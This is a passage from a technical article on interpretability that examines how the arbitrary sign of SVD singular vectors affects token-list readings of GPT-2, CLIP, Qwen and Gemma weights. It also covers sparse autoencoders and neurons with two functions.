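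3. Multiply one of them by the transposed embedding matrix, which GPT-2 also uses as its unembedding matrix. This gives about 50,000 scores, one for each token.
4. Sort the scores and list the tokens at the top.

Step 2 selects the read vectors of the MLP input matrix and the write vectors of the MLP output matrix. It doesn't determine which side to read for an OV matrix, because the vectors on both sides have the dimension of the residual stream. The researchers typically took the right singular vectors.

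Many of the lists had an obvious theme. In layer 22, the lists for one head's vectors covered writing, recordings, newspapers and social media, while those for another's covered countries, cities and other places. Matrices of random numbers gave no such themes, so the projection itself doesn't produce them.

No step in this procedure sets a sign. The researchers knew that the SVD leaves the sign open, and they showed both ends of some vectors. But most of their lists show only the top tokens, which may explain at least one of their observations. They found that the top tokens for a head's first singular vector are usually very common words, and they singled out head 3 in layer 22 because its top tokens seemed to be the rarest ones instead. They also reported that the two ends of a first singular vector are almost always the most and the least frequent tokens. If that holds for head 3, the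 head may be no different from the others, and the SVD may have returned its first pair of singular vectors with both signs flipped.

The sign caused a more visible problem when the researchers edited the model. They removed one term σuvᵀ from an OV matrix, recomputed the SVD and listed the tokens again to check that only one theme had gone. Some of the remaining vectors now had the opposite sign, so the new lists didn't match the old ones until the researchers displayed both ends of each vector. Aligning each new vector with its old version would also have worked, because removing one term leaves the others unchanged.

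The researchers also built a search tool. It embeds a set of words, such as words about fire, and looks for singular vectors whose cosine with the result is large, using a threshold of 0.15. Their search for fire also turned up vectors for ice and rain, which had strongly negative cosines. A search that kept only cosines above 0.15 would miss a fire vector if the SVD returned it with its sign flipped. Searching by absolute cosine finds the vector whichever sign it has, and the user can then look at both ends.

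### Does one label cover one end?

To measure how often the method works, the researchers labelled the first 40 singular vectors of the MLP input matrix in each of the 24 blocks by hand, 960 in total, which took about six hours. They counted a vector as interpretable if roughly 70 to 80% of its listed tokens fitted a theme.

The study's main figure covers the same range but measures the share of singular vectors that were highly interpretable, which was about 70 to 80% of the top 50 in the later blocks. An automated check with GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, gave a similar share for the first 30 vectors of the MLP matrices in three sizes of GPT-2. The share rose from about 40–50% in early blocks to 80–90% in late ones.

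These figures are best treated as a historical record, because the researchers had no correct answers to check the labels against and found some of their own labels debatable. When they interpreted the vectors by hand, those further down the list were harder to interpret, but GPT-3's labels didn't show this pattern.

The number of labels suggests that each verdict concerned one end of a vector, since the 960 vectors have 1,920 ends. The procedure also describes each vector by its top tokens. The GPT-3 check is clearer evidence, because its printed prompt contains a single list of 15 tokens and a request for a single theme.

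Reading an arbitrary end doesn't necessarily bias the percentage. If the sign that the SVD returns has nothing to do with how readable an end is, a figure of 75% is a fair estimate of the share of *ends* that are readable. What it doesn't determine is the share of vectors, which depends on how the two ends are related:

| Relation between the two ends | At least one end readable | Both ends readable |
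|---|---|---|
| Always the same verdict | 75% | 75% |
| Independent verdicts | 94% | 56% |
| Never both unreadable | 100% | 50% |

The choice of sign affects individual labels more than the overall percentage. If the verdicts on the two ends were independent, flipping the sign of every pair would change the label of 38% of the vectors but leave the overall percentage about the same.

### Choosing an end by the size of its scores

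One way to avoid choosing the sign arbitrarily is to pick the sign that puts the token with the largest absolute score at the top. This applies the largest-entry rule to token scores instead of the vector's own entries. Unlike the original rule, it doesn't depend on the coordinate axes of the residual stream, but it does depend on something else that has no effect on the model's predictions.

Suppose a vector gives these scores to four tokens:

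| Token | Score | Score minus the mean (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| fire | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| flame | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| frost | −1.1 | −1.3 |
| ice | −2.0 | −2.2 |

In the first column of scores, "fire" has the largest absolute value, so the rule keeps the sign and the list starts with "fire" and "flame". After we subtract the mean, "ice" has the largest absolute value, so the rule flips the vector and the list starts with "ice" and "frost".

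The subtraction doesn't change any probability, because the model turns logits into probabilities with softmax, which depends only on the differences between scores. If the four scores were the model's logits, "fire" would have a probability of 56% both before and after the subtraction.

Subtracting any constant above 0.05 from both scores gives "ice" the larger absolute score, and nothing in the model's output favors one constant over another. The gap of 4.1 between "fire" and "ice" is the same for every constant, but it doesn't determine which end to read.

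Such a constant can easily be present in a real model. If we add the same vector d to every token's unembedding vector, every token's score along a write vector u changes by d·u, but the model's predictions stay the same, provided it uses a separate matrix to embed its input. Two analysts could therefore apply the same rule to the same model and get opposite lists if only one of them centred the unembedding matrix.

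Always subtracting the mean removes this disagreement, but the mean depends on the vocabulary. A real vocabulary often contains several versions of a word, such as "fire" with and without a capital letter or a leading space, and each counts separately in the mean. If we add two tokens about heat to the example, with scores of 2.0 and 1.9, the mean rises from 0.2 to 0.78. "Ice" is then 2.8 below the mean and "fire" only 1.3 above it, although neither token's score has changed.

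A token's score also depends on the length of its unembedding vector, so a token with a long vector can have a large score even if its direction is only weakly aligned with the singular vector. Dividing each score by that length gives the cosine, which may rank a different token first.

### Choosing the more coherent end

Researchers can also compare the two lists and keep the one that makes more sense. This may well produce the most informative example for a figure. But if they use the chosen lists to measure how interpretable the vectors are, the selection itself raises the score.

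Suppose a judge finds a theme in 10% of lists of random tokens. If the judge sees two independent lists for each vector and keeps the better one, the rate rises to 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the judge gives normally distributed scores instead of a yes or no, the better of two random lists scores on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean.

The bias matters more when the judge tends to find themes. The 2022 researchers found that GPT-3 often gave themes for lists that had none, especially when most examples in its prompt had one. They therefore used mostly examples without a theme and added a second prompt to check each answer, but they still suspected the final figures were too high. Giving GPT-3 two chances per vector would have raised them further.

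In a fair comparison, the analyst also chooses between two ends for the random baseline. Alternatively, the analyst can choose the end using the tokens at odd positions in each list and judge it using the tokens at even positions. For random lists, the choice then gives no advantage.

Even without this bias, coherence doesn't show which end the model uses. A pair may write towards an incoherent mixture of tokens on most inputs and only rarely towards a coherent list of animals. To find out, we need to measure the model's activations, as the average-write rule does.

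The options compare as follows:

| Choice | What determines the end | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the top only | The SVD routine | Showing that readable vectors exist | Misses whatever is at the other end |
| Show both ends | Nothing, since no choice is needed | Searches, comparisons, published lists | Twice as much to read |
| Largest token score | Score sizes and the constant subtracted | A repeatable order for display | Changes that leave predictions alone can reverse it |
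| More coherent list | A judge | Picking illustrations | Inflates interpretability rates |
| Activations or labels | Data chosen by the analyst | Claims about what the model does | Needs data, and may depend on the mix of inputs |

Showing both ends is the safest default. It takes one extra line of code, and a flip only swaps the two lists.

### Reading the output layer

More recent work still reads only the top end. Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, applies the SVD to the unembedding matrix itself, in open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Each u has one entry per token, so it ranks the vocabulary without a separate projection.

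The printed code computes the SVD, sorts each left singular vector from the highest entry down, and decodes the first tokens, without setting or checking the vector's sign. Miyashita reads the top 20 tokens of the first 30 vectors and interprets them as the tokens that the model selects most readily when its final stream vector aligns with v. That is correct, but when the stream vector points along −v, the model favours the tokens at the bottom of the sorted list. The normalisation step before the unembedding matrix fixes the stream vector's length but allows either direction.

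Miyashita measures how closely the tokens in a list are related with a Vocabulary Cluster Score (VCS), the average cosine between their unembedding vectors. The score also describes only one end, so a sign flip can change it. It is an unreliable way to automate the choice of the more coherent end, because a high score may not reflect a shared meaning and a list with a shared meaning can score low. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B, a list of Korean characters scores 0.64 because the characters belong to the same script. In Google's Gemma-2-2B, a list of English adverbs such as "ironically", "needlessly" and "inevitably" has a clear common theme but scores only 0.28.

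Gemma also shows how much a top-only list can depend on signs. The top tokens of its first, fifth and sixth vectors all include old English words printed with the long s, a letter that looks like an f, and many of the same words appear in all three lists. These vectors are perpendicular, so they can't be three copies of one direction. More likely, the old words share a direction that has a component along each of the three vectors. If the SVD had returned any of the three pairs flipped, which it could have, the old words would have been at the bottom of that vector's list, and a top-only reading would have described the vector by the tokens at its other end.

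This matters for the paper's main proposal, to use the method as a safety check before developers release a model. Miyashita found vocabulary in several Qwen vectors that seemed too offensive to publish, in both the base model and the version trained to follow instructions. A sign flip can't create this finding, because the tokens are at one end of those vectors whichever sign is chosen. But Miyashita also reports that the other two models have no such clusters, and reading only the top tokens can't establish that. The top lists for Gemma hold at most 600 of the 256,000 tokens in its vocabulary, and an offensive cluster at the bottom of a vector would not appear in any of them. Auditors should read the bottom 20 tokens as well.

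Another measure in the paper avoids the problem by using absolute values, which are the same for every choice of signs. To find glitch tokens, which make a model behave erratically, Miyashita adds up σₖ|uₖ(t)| over all the singular vectors, where uₖ(t) is the entry of uₖ for token t. Unusually low totals indicate tokens that the model may hardly have seen in training. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the method picked out a Chinese-language token that users had already reported as a glitch.

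### Could a flip explain the change in Qwen?

Miyashita also compares base models with their instruction-trained versions. In Gemma, the lists of top tokens hardly changed. In Qwen, the top tokens of several vectors changed from punctuation and brackets to words from languages such as Turkish, Korean and English. For the second vector, the VCS fell from 0.33 to 0.23. Miyashita concludes that the training reassigned these directions from symbols to words.

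A sign flip could produce the same result without any reassignment. Suppose the second vector of the base model has brackets at the top and multilingual words at the bottom. If the weights barely change but the SVD returns the new pair flipped, the multilingual words move to the top. The VCS would also change, because it would now describe different tokens.

Gemma provides some evidence against frequent sign flips. Its scores changed by less than 0.003 and all 30 lists kept the same tokens, so the SVD apparently returned the same signs for two very similar matrices. But Qwen's weights may have changed more, and a larger change makes a sign flip more likely.

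A rival explanation doesn't involve signs. Qwen's first singular value is 135.43 and its second is 22.88, but after that they fall slowly, to 14.31 for the twentieth. From the second to the twentieth, the average gap between neighbours is about 0.48. Adding a matrix whose largest singular value is 0.5, less than 0.4% of σ₁, could therefore mix neighbouring singular vectors or swap their order.

Miyashita cites a theorem about small changes to a matrix to argue that such training is unlikely to rotate the leading vectors much. The theorem limits a vector's rotation more tightly when its singular value is further from the others. Qwen's first and second singular values are 112.55 apart, so the limit is tight for the first vector, but it is much looser for the second.

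The top lists and their scores can't distinguish between these explanations, but the singular vectors can. Because the two models have the same vocabulary and stream size, we can compare their vectors directly:

| Explanation | Cosines with the old second pair | What else to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Sign flip | Near −1 for both u and v | The old bottom list becomes the new top list |
| Change of order | Near 0 at the same position, near 1 or −1 at another | The old list reappears under another number, at one end or the other |
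| Mixing | Moderate for several new vectors | The space that the neighbouring vectors span together stays nearly the same |
| Reassigned direction | Low for all the leading vectors | The space itself changes |

A quick check is to compute the VCS of both ends in both models. If only the sign flipped, the same bracket list would appear at the bottom of the new vector, with a score still close to 0.33. If the brackets have disappeared from both ends, a flip can't fully explain the change.

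### Explaining one end with concepts

Gentile and colleagues use phrases instead of tokens to interpret the OV matrices of CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. Their method, SITH, describes each singular vector as a combination of a few phrases from ConceptNet, a dictionary of about 1.35 million concepts.

1. Project the singular vector into the shared space.
2. Find the concept with the highest dot product with it.
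3. Find the best non-negative weight for that concept and subtract the result from the vector.
4. Choose another concept that matches what is left, with a bonus for similarity to those already chosen.
5. Refit all the weights, keeping them non-negative, and repeat until there are five concepts.

In the last layer they studied, for example, the first write vector of head 8 becomes a mixture of "pink red", "red telephone" and three similar phrases, so they label it "red".

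Non-negative weights make the explanations easy to read, because no explanation includes a term like "minus red". They also limit each explanation to one end of the singular vector. Suppose the dictionary contains only "red", at (1, 0), and "blue", at (0, 1). The vector (1, 0) is exactly 1 times "red", but no non-negative combination comes closer to (−1, 0) than zero does. The same singular vector would therefore have a perfect explanation with one sign and none with the other.

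Gentile and colleagues give no rule for choosing the sign, and their algorithm starts from the vector as supplied. For their checks, they retrieve the images most similar to each singular vector and ask a language model whether the images match the phrases. These checks don't reveal which end was chosen, because the phrases and images come from the same end and can match well whichever end it is.

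The method keeps the two sides of a pair consistent. The colour head, for example, has pairs that read "orange" and write "purple", or read "yellow" and write "blue". On their project page, Gentile and colleagues describe another head that reads "house rooms" and writes "outdoor locations". Each description gives one of the pair's two rules. In the last example, the other rule applies when the input points away from "house rooms", and describing it requires new explanations for both reversed vectors.

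### Why the two ends aren't mirror images

With plain token projection, we can read the other end at the bottom of the list. We can't simply reverse a SITH explanation, even apart from the non-negative weights, because of how SITH corrects for a known difference between CLIP's image and text embeddings, which occupy different regions of the shared space. Gentile and colleagues subtract the average image embedding from each projected singular vector and the average text embedding from each concept.

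Let p be the projected singular vector, scaled to length one, and let μ be the average image embedding. The method explains the direction of p − μ. Flipping the singular vector changes p to −p, and the method then explains the direction of −p − μ. The exact opposite of p − μ is −p + μ, so before rescaling, the flipped result differs from the exact opposite by 2μ.

For example, let p = (1, 0) and μ = (0, 0.5). Scaled to length one, the two ends are

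- (0.89, −0.45) with the original sign
- (−0.89, −0.45) after the flip

The cosine between the two ends is −0.6 instead of −1. If μ were (0, 0.8), it would be −0.22. A concept at (0, −1), which points directly away from the average image, has a positive dot product with both ends and could appear in both explanations.

Subtracting the average makes sense for an image embedding, which contains the average as a component. A singular vector is a direction in which a head can push the embedding. It needn't contain the average, so the subtraction may add −μ to both ends instead of removing anything. CLIP's final normalisation step, which the method applies before the projection, can further break the symmetry between the two ends if it adds a fixed vector. To explain the other end, an analyst therefore has to flip the singular vector at the start and repeat the whole calculation.

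### Comparing and editing CLIP

Gentile and colleagues do account for the sign when they compare models. They fine-tuned CLIP on images of flowers, pets and birds, then matched each head's write vectors before and after fine-tuning by absolute cosine. They weighted the matches by the singular values and found that the vectors had changed little. However, the comparison uses only the write vectors, so a head that had learned to write the opposite of its earlier output for the same input would still get a perfect score.

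Their edits depend on which end of each singular vector the explanations describe. To stop CLIP from relying on backgrounds when it classifies birds, they asked a language model to rate the explanations of 4,096 singular vectors and set σ to zero for those related to a place or background. Accuracy on the hardest group of images rose from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of vectors at random lowered it to 45.1%. The selection found useful vectors, but it could have missed some whose background concepts were at the unexplained end. Each deletion also removed whatever was at the unexplained end of that vector.

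A second edit reverses some pairs. To suppress sexual, violent and other unsafe content, Gentile and colleagues set σ to zero for vectors that the language model rated as strongly related to it, and to −1 for those it rated as moderately related. They intended the negative value to push the representation away from unsafe content. This works for inputs on one side of the read vector but does the opposite on the other side. For a pair with σ = 2 whose write vector points towards unsafe content, the effects are:

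| Reading of the input | Original | σ = 0 | σ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 towards unsafe content | nothing | 1 away from it |
| −1 | 2 away from unsafe content | nothing | 1 towards it |

Flipping both vectors in the original pair would only swap the readings in this table's two rows. The edit reverses the relative sign, so a new SVD would give a singular value of 1, with either the read vector or the write vector reversed.

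The new value is also −1 regardless of the original size of σ, so a pair with σ = 0.2 would write five times as strongly as before, in the opposite direction. Reversing a pair changes σ by σ + 1, while deleting it changes σ by only σ, so the edit can alter a moderately related vector more than a strongly related one with a similar σ.

After both kinds of edit, the model retrieved the matching safe caption among its first ten results for 40.4% of unsafe image queries, up from 38.9%. For unsafe text queries, the equivalent figure for safe images rose from 29.3% to 29.5%. Gentile and colleagues report the two edits together, so the reversals may have helped, done nothing, or cancelled some of the deletions' benefit. Repeating the test with σ set to zero for both groups of vectors would separate the two effects.

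## Do the two ends of a singular vector carry separate meanings?

The two ends of a singular vector can carry separate meanings, but a readable list of tokens at each end is weak evidence that they do. A sign convention determines only which end we call positive. Whether a trained model uses both ends depends on its inputs and how it processes them.

### What the GPT-2 lists contain

"The Singular Value Decompositions of Transformer Weight Matrices are Highly Interpretable" (2022) projects GPT-2 medium's singular vectors onto tokens and argues that the model can store different information at each end. Its clearest example is a vector from head 3 in layer 22, which has words about fire at one end and words about ice at the other. It reports that the two ends usually cover different aspects of the same broad subject, as in a vector that separates "hearing" from "listening".

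The exception is a head's first singular vector, which usually has frequent tokens at one end and rare ones at the other. One reader later noticed the glitch token "GoldMagikarp" at the rare end. The two ends of such a vector represent high and low values of one quantity, frequency, so they don't carry separate meanings.

These are selected examples. The researchers didn't count how many vectors had opposites at their ends, and they hadn't yet tested their idea that opposites in the weights reflect opposites in the residual stream.

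In one experiment, on a prompt that called for the word "fire", removing the head's fire vector lowered the probability of "fire" much more than removing other vectors did. Removing the ice vector raised it. These were two different singular vectors, so the result doesn't show that one vector carries both meanings. To show that, a single term would have to raise the probability of "fire" on prompts about fire and of "ice" on prompts about ice.

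### Why opposites might share a vector

A network that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let some of them overlap, and concepts that rarely occur together can share a line with little error. Suppose a network stores the strengths of two concepts, a and b, in one number, h = a − b. Later layers can recover a as ReLU(h) and b as ReLU(−h). This gives both values exactly when a is 0.8 and b is zero, but when both are 0.8, h is zero and the layers recover zero for each.

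How much two concepts interfere when stored at opposite ends of one vector depends on how often they occur together. Independent concepts that each occur on 1% of tokens occur together on 0.01%, and mutually exclusive concepts never do. When researchers trained small artificial networks on concepts that never occurred together, the networks tended to store them in opposite directions.

This argument could explain a pair like fire and ice, but it doesn't explain the more typical pattern. Text about hearing is often about listening too, so storing the two in opposite directions should work poorly. The 2022 researchers noted that related concepts stored this way would interfere with each other.

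A simpler explanation is that the head, with a rank of 64, can read from and write to only a small part of the residual stream, at most 64 of GPT-2 medium's 1,024 dimensions. If the tokens with the largest components in that part are mostly about sound, they will fill both ends of almost any direction within it.

### How unrelated content ends up on one vector

Every direction has highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens, so having a list of the lowest-scoring tokens is not evidence about the model. The SVD also requires its singular vectors to be perpendicular to each other, which can create a contrast between the two ends of a vector that isn't in the data.

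One commenter on the 2022 work compared it with latent semantic analysis, an older method that applies the SVD to a table of how often each word occurs in each document. That method also gives readable vectors. The commenter recalled that both ends were often readable, sometimes as opposites, but couldn't find the study. A small table shows how this can happen:

| Word | Document A | Document B | First left vector | Second left vector |
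|---|---|---|---|---|
| flame | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| smoke | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| tax | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| budget | 1 | 3 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The documents cover two unrelated subjects, fire and public finance. As with the eigenfaces, the first singular vector of an all-positive table has entries of one sign, and the second must have entries of both signs. Here the second vector has fire at one end and public finance at the other, so both ends are readable even though the two subjects aren't opposites.

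Another commenter suspected that the distinction between positive and negative ends was spurious, and suggested non-negative matrix factorization. This method writes a table as a sum of terms with no negative entries, so the terms cannot cancel one another. Here, one term can represent "flame" and "smoke" and another "tax" and "budget".

The method can't be applied directly to transformer weights, because they include negative numbers, which no sum of non-negative terms can reproduce. An analyst would first have to build a non-negative table, for example by separating the token scores that a head raises from those it lowers. That would force the components to be one-ended, so the results couldn't show whether the model uses two-ended ones.

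A similar problem arises with activations. A commenter on *sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* points out that if two features are perfectly anticorrelated, the data vary only along their difference. Suppose a network represents two such features as the orthogonal directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each input contains exactly one of them. After centring, the data lie at (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), so PCA returns (1, −1)/√2. The features appear as opposite ends of one component even though the cosine between them is zero.

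A model may also have more features than its singular vectors have ends. Another commenter on the GPT-2 work gave the example of a model that uses 10,000 features in 768 dimensions. The SVD of a matrix that reads from this 768-dimensional space returns at most 768 read vectors, with 1,536 ends, so most features can't have their own end.

Three features in a plane are enough to show the effect. Let a, b and c be unit vectors 120° apart, with a = (1, 0), and let a head copy a three times as strongly as the others:

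W = 3aaᵀ + bbᵀ + ccᵀ

This matrix is diagonal, with entries 3.5 and 1.5, so its singular vectors lie along the axes.

| Singular vector | Score of a | Score of b | Score of c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

The first vector has a at one end and a mixture of b and c at the other. The second puts b and c at opposite ends, although b is no more opposed to c than to a.

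### Lines and rays

Whether a bottom list means anything depends partly on the kind of feature the model uses. Some features behave like a line and have a signed strength, such as a position between male and female. Others behave like a ray and have a strength of zero or more. For example, a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge can be absent, but it has no obvious opposite. The SVD assigns a line to both kinds of feature.

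Researchers disagree about which kind to assume when they build sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that describe each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Most SAEs allow only non-negative strengths, so their features are rays. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, argue that this restriction splits natural contrasts into two features or loses one side of them. Their SAE keeps the strengths with the largest absolute values. If it can keep only one of the strengths 3, −4 and 1, it keeps −4, while a standard version keeps 3.

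One of the resulting features is positive for "man" and negative for "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. The signed version reconstructed activations more accurately than two standard versions across four language models. In tests of detecting and steering concepts, it sometimes matched or beat vectors computed from labelled examples.

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also favours one signed feature over two mutually exclusive ones, which use twice as many dictionary entries. Its signed features use learned thresholds for positive and negative evidence.

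However, better reconstruction doesn't establish that the two ends belong together. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), allowing negative strengths effectively doubles a dictionary's capacity without adding parameters. An SAE could use that extra capacity to put two unrelated rays on one line, provided they seldom occur together. The man–woman feature is good evidence that the two ends of one line belong together, but we can't infer from the overall scores how many other lines are like it.

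### Interpreting each end as a feature

Cho and colleagues interpret both ends of every vector, so they don't have to choose a sign. They study a model with 512 attention heads and take the top three vectors of each of four kinds from every head (the query and key vectors of the QK matrix and the read and write vectors of the OV matrix). Counting each end separately gives 2 × 512 × 3 × 4 = 12,288 features.

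1. They load the vectors and their negatives into a standard SAE encoder with a ReLU, so that each end responds only to inputs on its own side.
2. They run 5 million tokens of text through the model and collect the 16 examples that activate each end most strongly.
3. A language model writes a description of what those examples share.
4. To score the description, they test whether it identifies 8 activating examples among 20 random non-activating ones.

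The score is F1, which combines the share of activating examples found with the share of selections that are correct. Cho and colleagues give 0.143 as the score for random prediction. That seems too low for this mix of examples, since flipping a coin for each one would score about 0.36 and selecting all 28 would score 0.44. The best published descriptions score far above both. For example, the negative ends of the first two read vectors in head 25 of layer 11 respond to Christmas and Halloween respectively, and their descriptions score 0.93 and 0.96.

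These examples show that a negative end can be readable, but not that both ends of one vector can be, because the main table of examples never lists the two together. Many features also scored zero. Cho and colleagues suggest that these may have abstract functions that a description of the text can't capture, but an end could also score zero because few inputs reach it or because it mixes unrelated features. Comparing the scores of each vector's two ends would show whether zeros usually occur opposite readable ends.

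Their causal test does not separate the ends either. In the same head, the second QK pair links holiday-related words, and setting its singular value to zero weakened the attention from "pumpkin" to "Halloween". This result supports the description of the pair, but zeroing the singular value removes matches at both the positive and negative ends.

Elsewhere in the paper, Cho and colleagues combine the two ends. To test whether informative words align with a head's leading vectors, they add up absolute projections, such as ω|v·x|, where ω is the singular value. These sums can show how strongly a head responds, but not whether informative words favour one end.

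The map of attention heads represents each head by one long vector that joins q, k, −q and −k, where q and k are the head's first query and key vectors. This includes both ends of each vector but doesn't remove the sign ambiguity. Flipping the signs of q and k together turns (q, k, −q, −k) into its exact negative, (−q, −k, q, k), so the same head could appear in two distant places on the map. The separate distance formula doesn't have this problem because it compares whole terms, λqkᵀ, which the joint flip leaves unchanged.

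### Neurons with two functions

The best evidence that a model can use both signs of one component comes from MLP neurons. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* finds that the model uses the negative range of a small group of neurons that respond differently to similar inputs. This challenges the practice of interpreting neurons only by their large positive inputs.

Gated neurons make this easier to study, because their output can be strongly positive or strongly negative. As described earlier, such a neuron multiplies Swish(g·x) by w·x, so there are four combinations of signs. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) ran the language model OLMo-7B on about 20 million tokens, counted how often each combination occurred for every neuron, and collected the strongest examples. One neuron in the last layer has an output vector close to the direction for "again", while its g and w are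 both close to the opposite direction.

| g·x | w·x | Share of cases | Effect on "again" | Strongest examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive | negative | 67.7% | lowers it | next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" |
| negative | negative | 17.3% | raises it | "again" is a plausible next word |
| positive | positive | part of the remaining 15% | raises it | no clear pattern |
| negative | positive | part of the remaining 15% | lowers it | no clear pattern |

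The two readings did not have the same sign most of the time, although Gerstner and Schütze had expected them to because g and w are so similar. The most readable combination was far from the most common, and a search for the largest positive outputs would have missed it because Swish turns a negative gate reading into a small number. Anyone looking only at the weights would have misjudged how the model uses this neuron.

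*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) describes a neuron in Gemma-2-2B with two coherent functions. It activates positively on technical text about negation and polarity, such as comparisons in computer code, and promotes words like "negative" and "positive". It activates negatively on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817", and promotes "until", "wait" and "wasn't". The two functions are at most loosely related, and neither is the opposite of the other.

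Their method breaks a neuron's weight vector into "channels", directions in which a few tokens have extreme scores, and computes the skewness of each channel's token scores. If the tokens are ranked by score, the distinctive ones are at the top when the skewness is positive and at the bottom when it is negative. Reversing a channel flips the sign of its skewness and reverses the ranking, so the method picks out the same tokens either way.

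Avrahamy and colleagues use skewness to write separate descriptions of a neuron's positive and negative activations. A language model judged competing descriptions for 20 neurons. Descriptions of positive activations won 78.3% of their matches when they used only the w channels with positive skewness, and 35.0% when they used all the channels. For negative activations, the figures were 57.5% and 37.5%. The sample is small, but mixing the two signs made the descriptions worse in both cases.

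A singular vector could likewise combine several one-ended features, some at each end. But these results don't show how often that happens. Training acts on each neuron as a unit with its own nonlinear step, whereas an analyst computes singular vectors after training and requires them to be perpendicular.

### Testing a particular vector

We can start to test whether a model uses both ends of a read vector v by looking at the distribution of v·x over ordinary text. If 99% of the values lie close to 0.1 and the rest extend up to 5, the vector is effectively one-sided, and its negative end describes inputs that the model almost never receives. If the distribution has long tails on both sides, the model uses both ends. The typical value is a better dividing line between the ends than zero, because inputs often share a component that shifts v·x away from zero.

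The next step is to disable one end at a time. For an OV pair, we can replace every reading below the typical value with the typical value, which disables the negative end and leaves the positive end intact. If the positive end stands for fire and the negative end for ice, this should impair predictions about ice and leave those about fire almost unchanged. The test should use new prompts, chosen from the descriptions before anyone looks at the readings.

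| Result | Likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| Inputs reach both ends, and each removal impairs the predicted subject | Two meanings |
| Inputs reach only one end | One meaning, with an unused list at the other end |
| Predictions change steadily along the whole vector, as with word frequency | One graded quantity |
| Inputs reach both ends, but removing either has no predictable effect | No support for either description |

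A test of readability also needs a baseline of random directions. Directions drawn from the whole residual stream are too weak a baseline, because most of each one lies outside the space that the head reads. A stricter baseline rotates the head's read vectors at random within that space and gives both ends of each new direction to the same judge. If these directions have two readable ends just as often, the themes come from the space as a whole and not from the SVD's choice of axes.

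Claiming that the ends are opposites requires one more control, because a judge can find a contrast between almost any two lists. We can show the judge the top list of one vector with five bottom lists, one from the same vector and four from other vectors in the head, and ask which bottom list is the opposite of the top list. A judge who guessed would be right 20% of the time.
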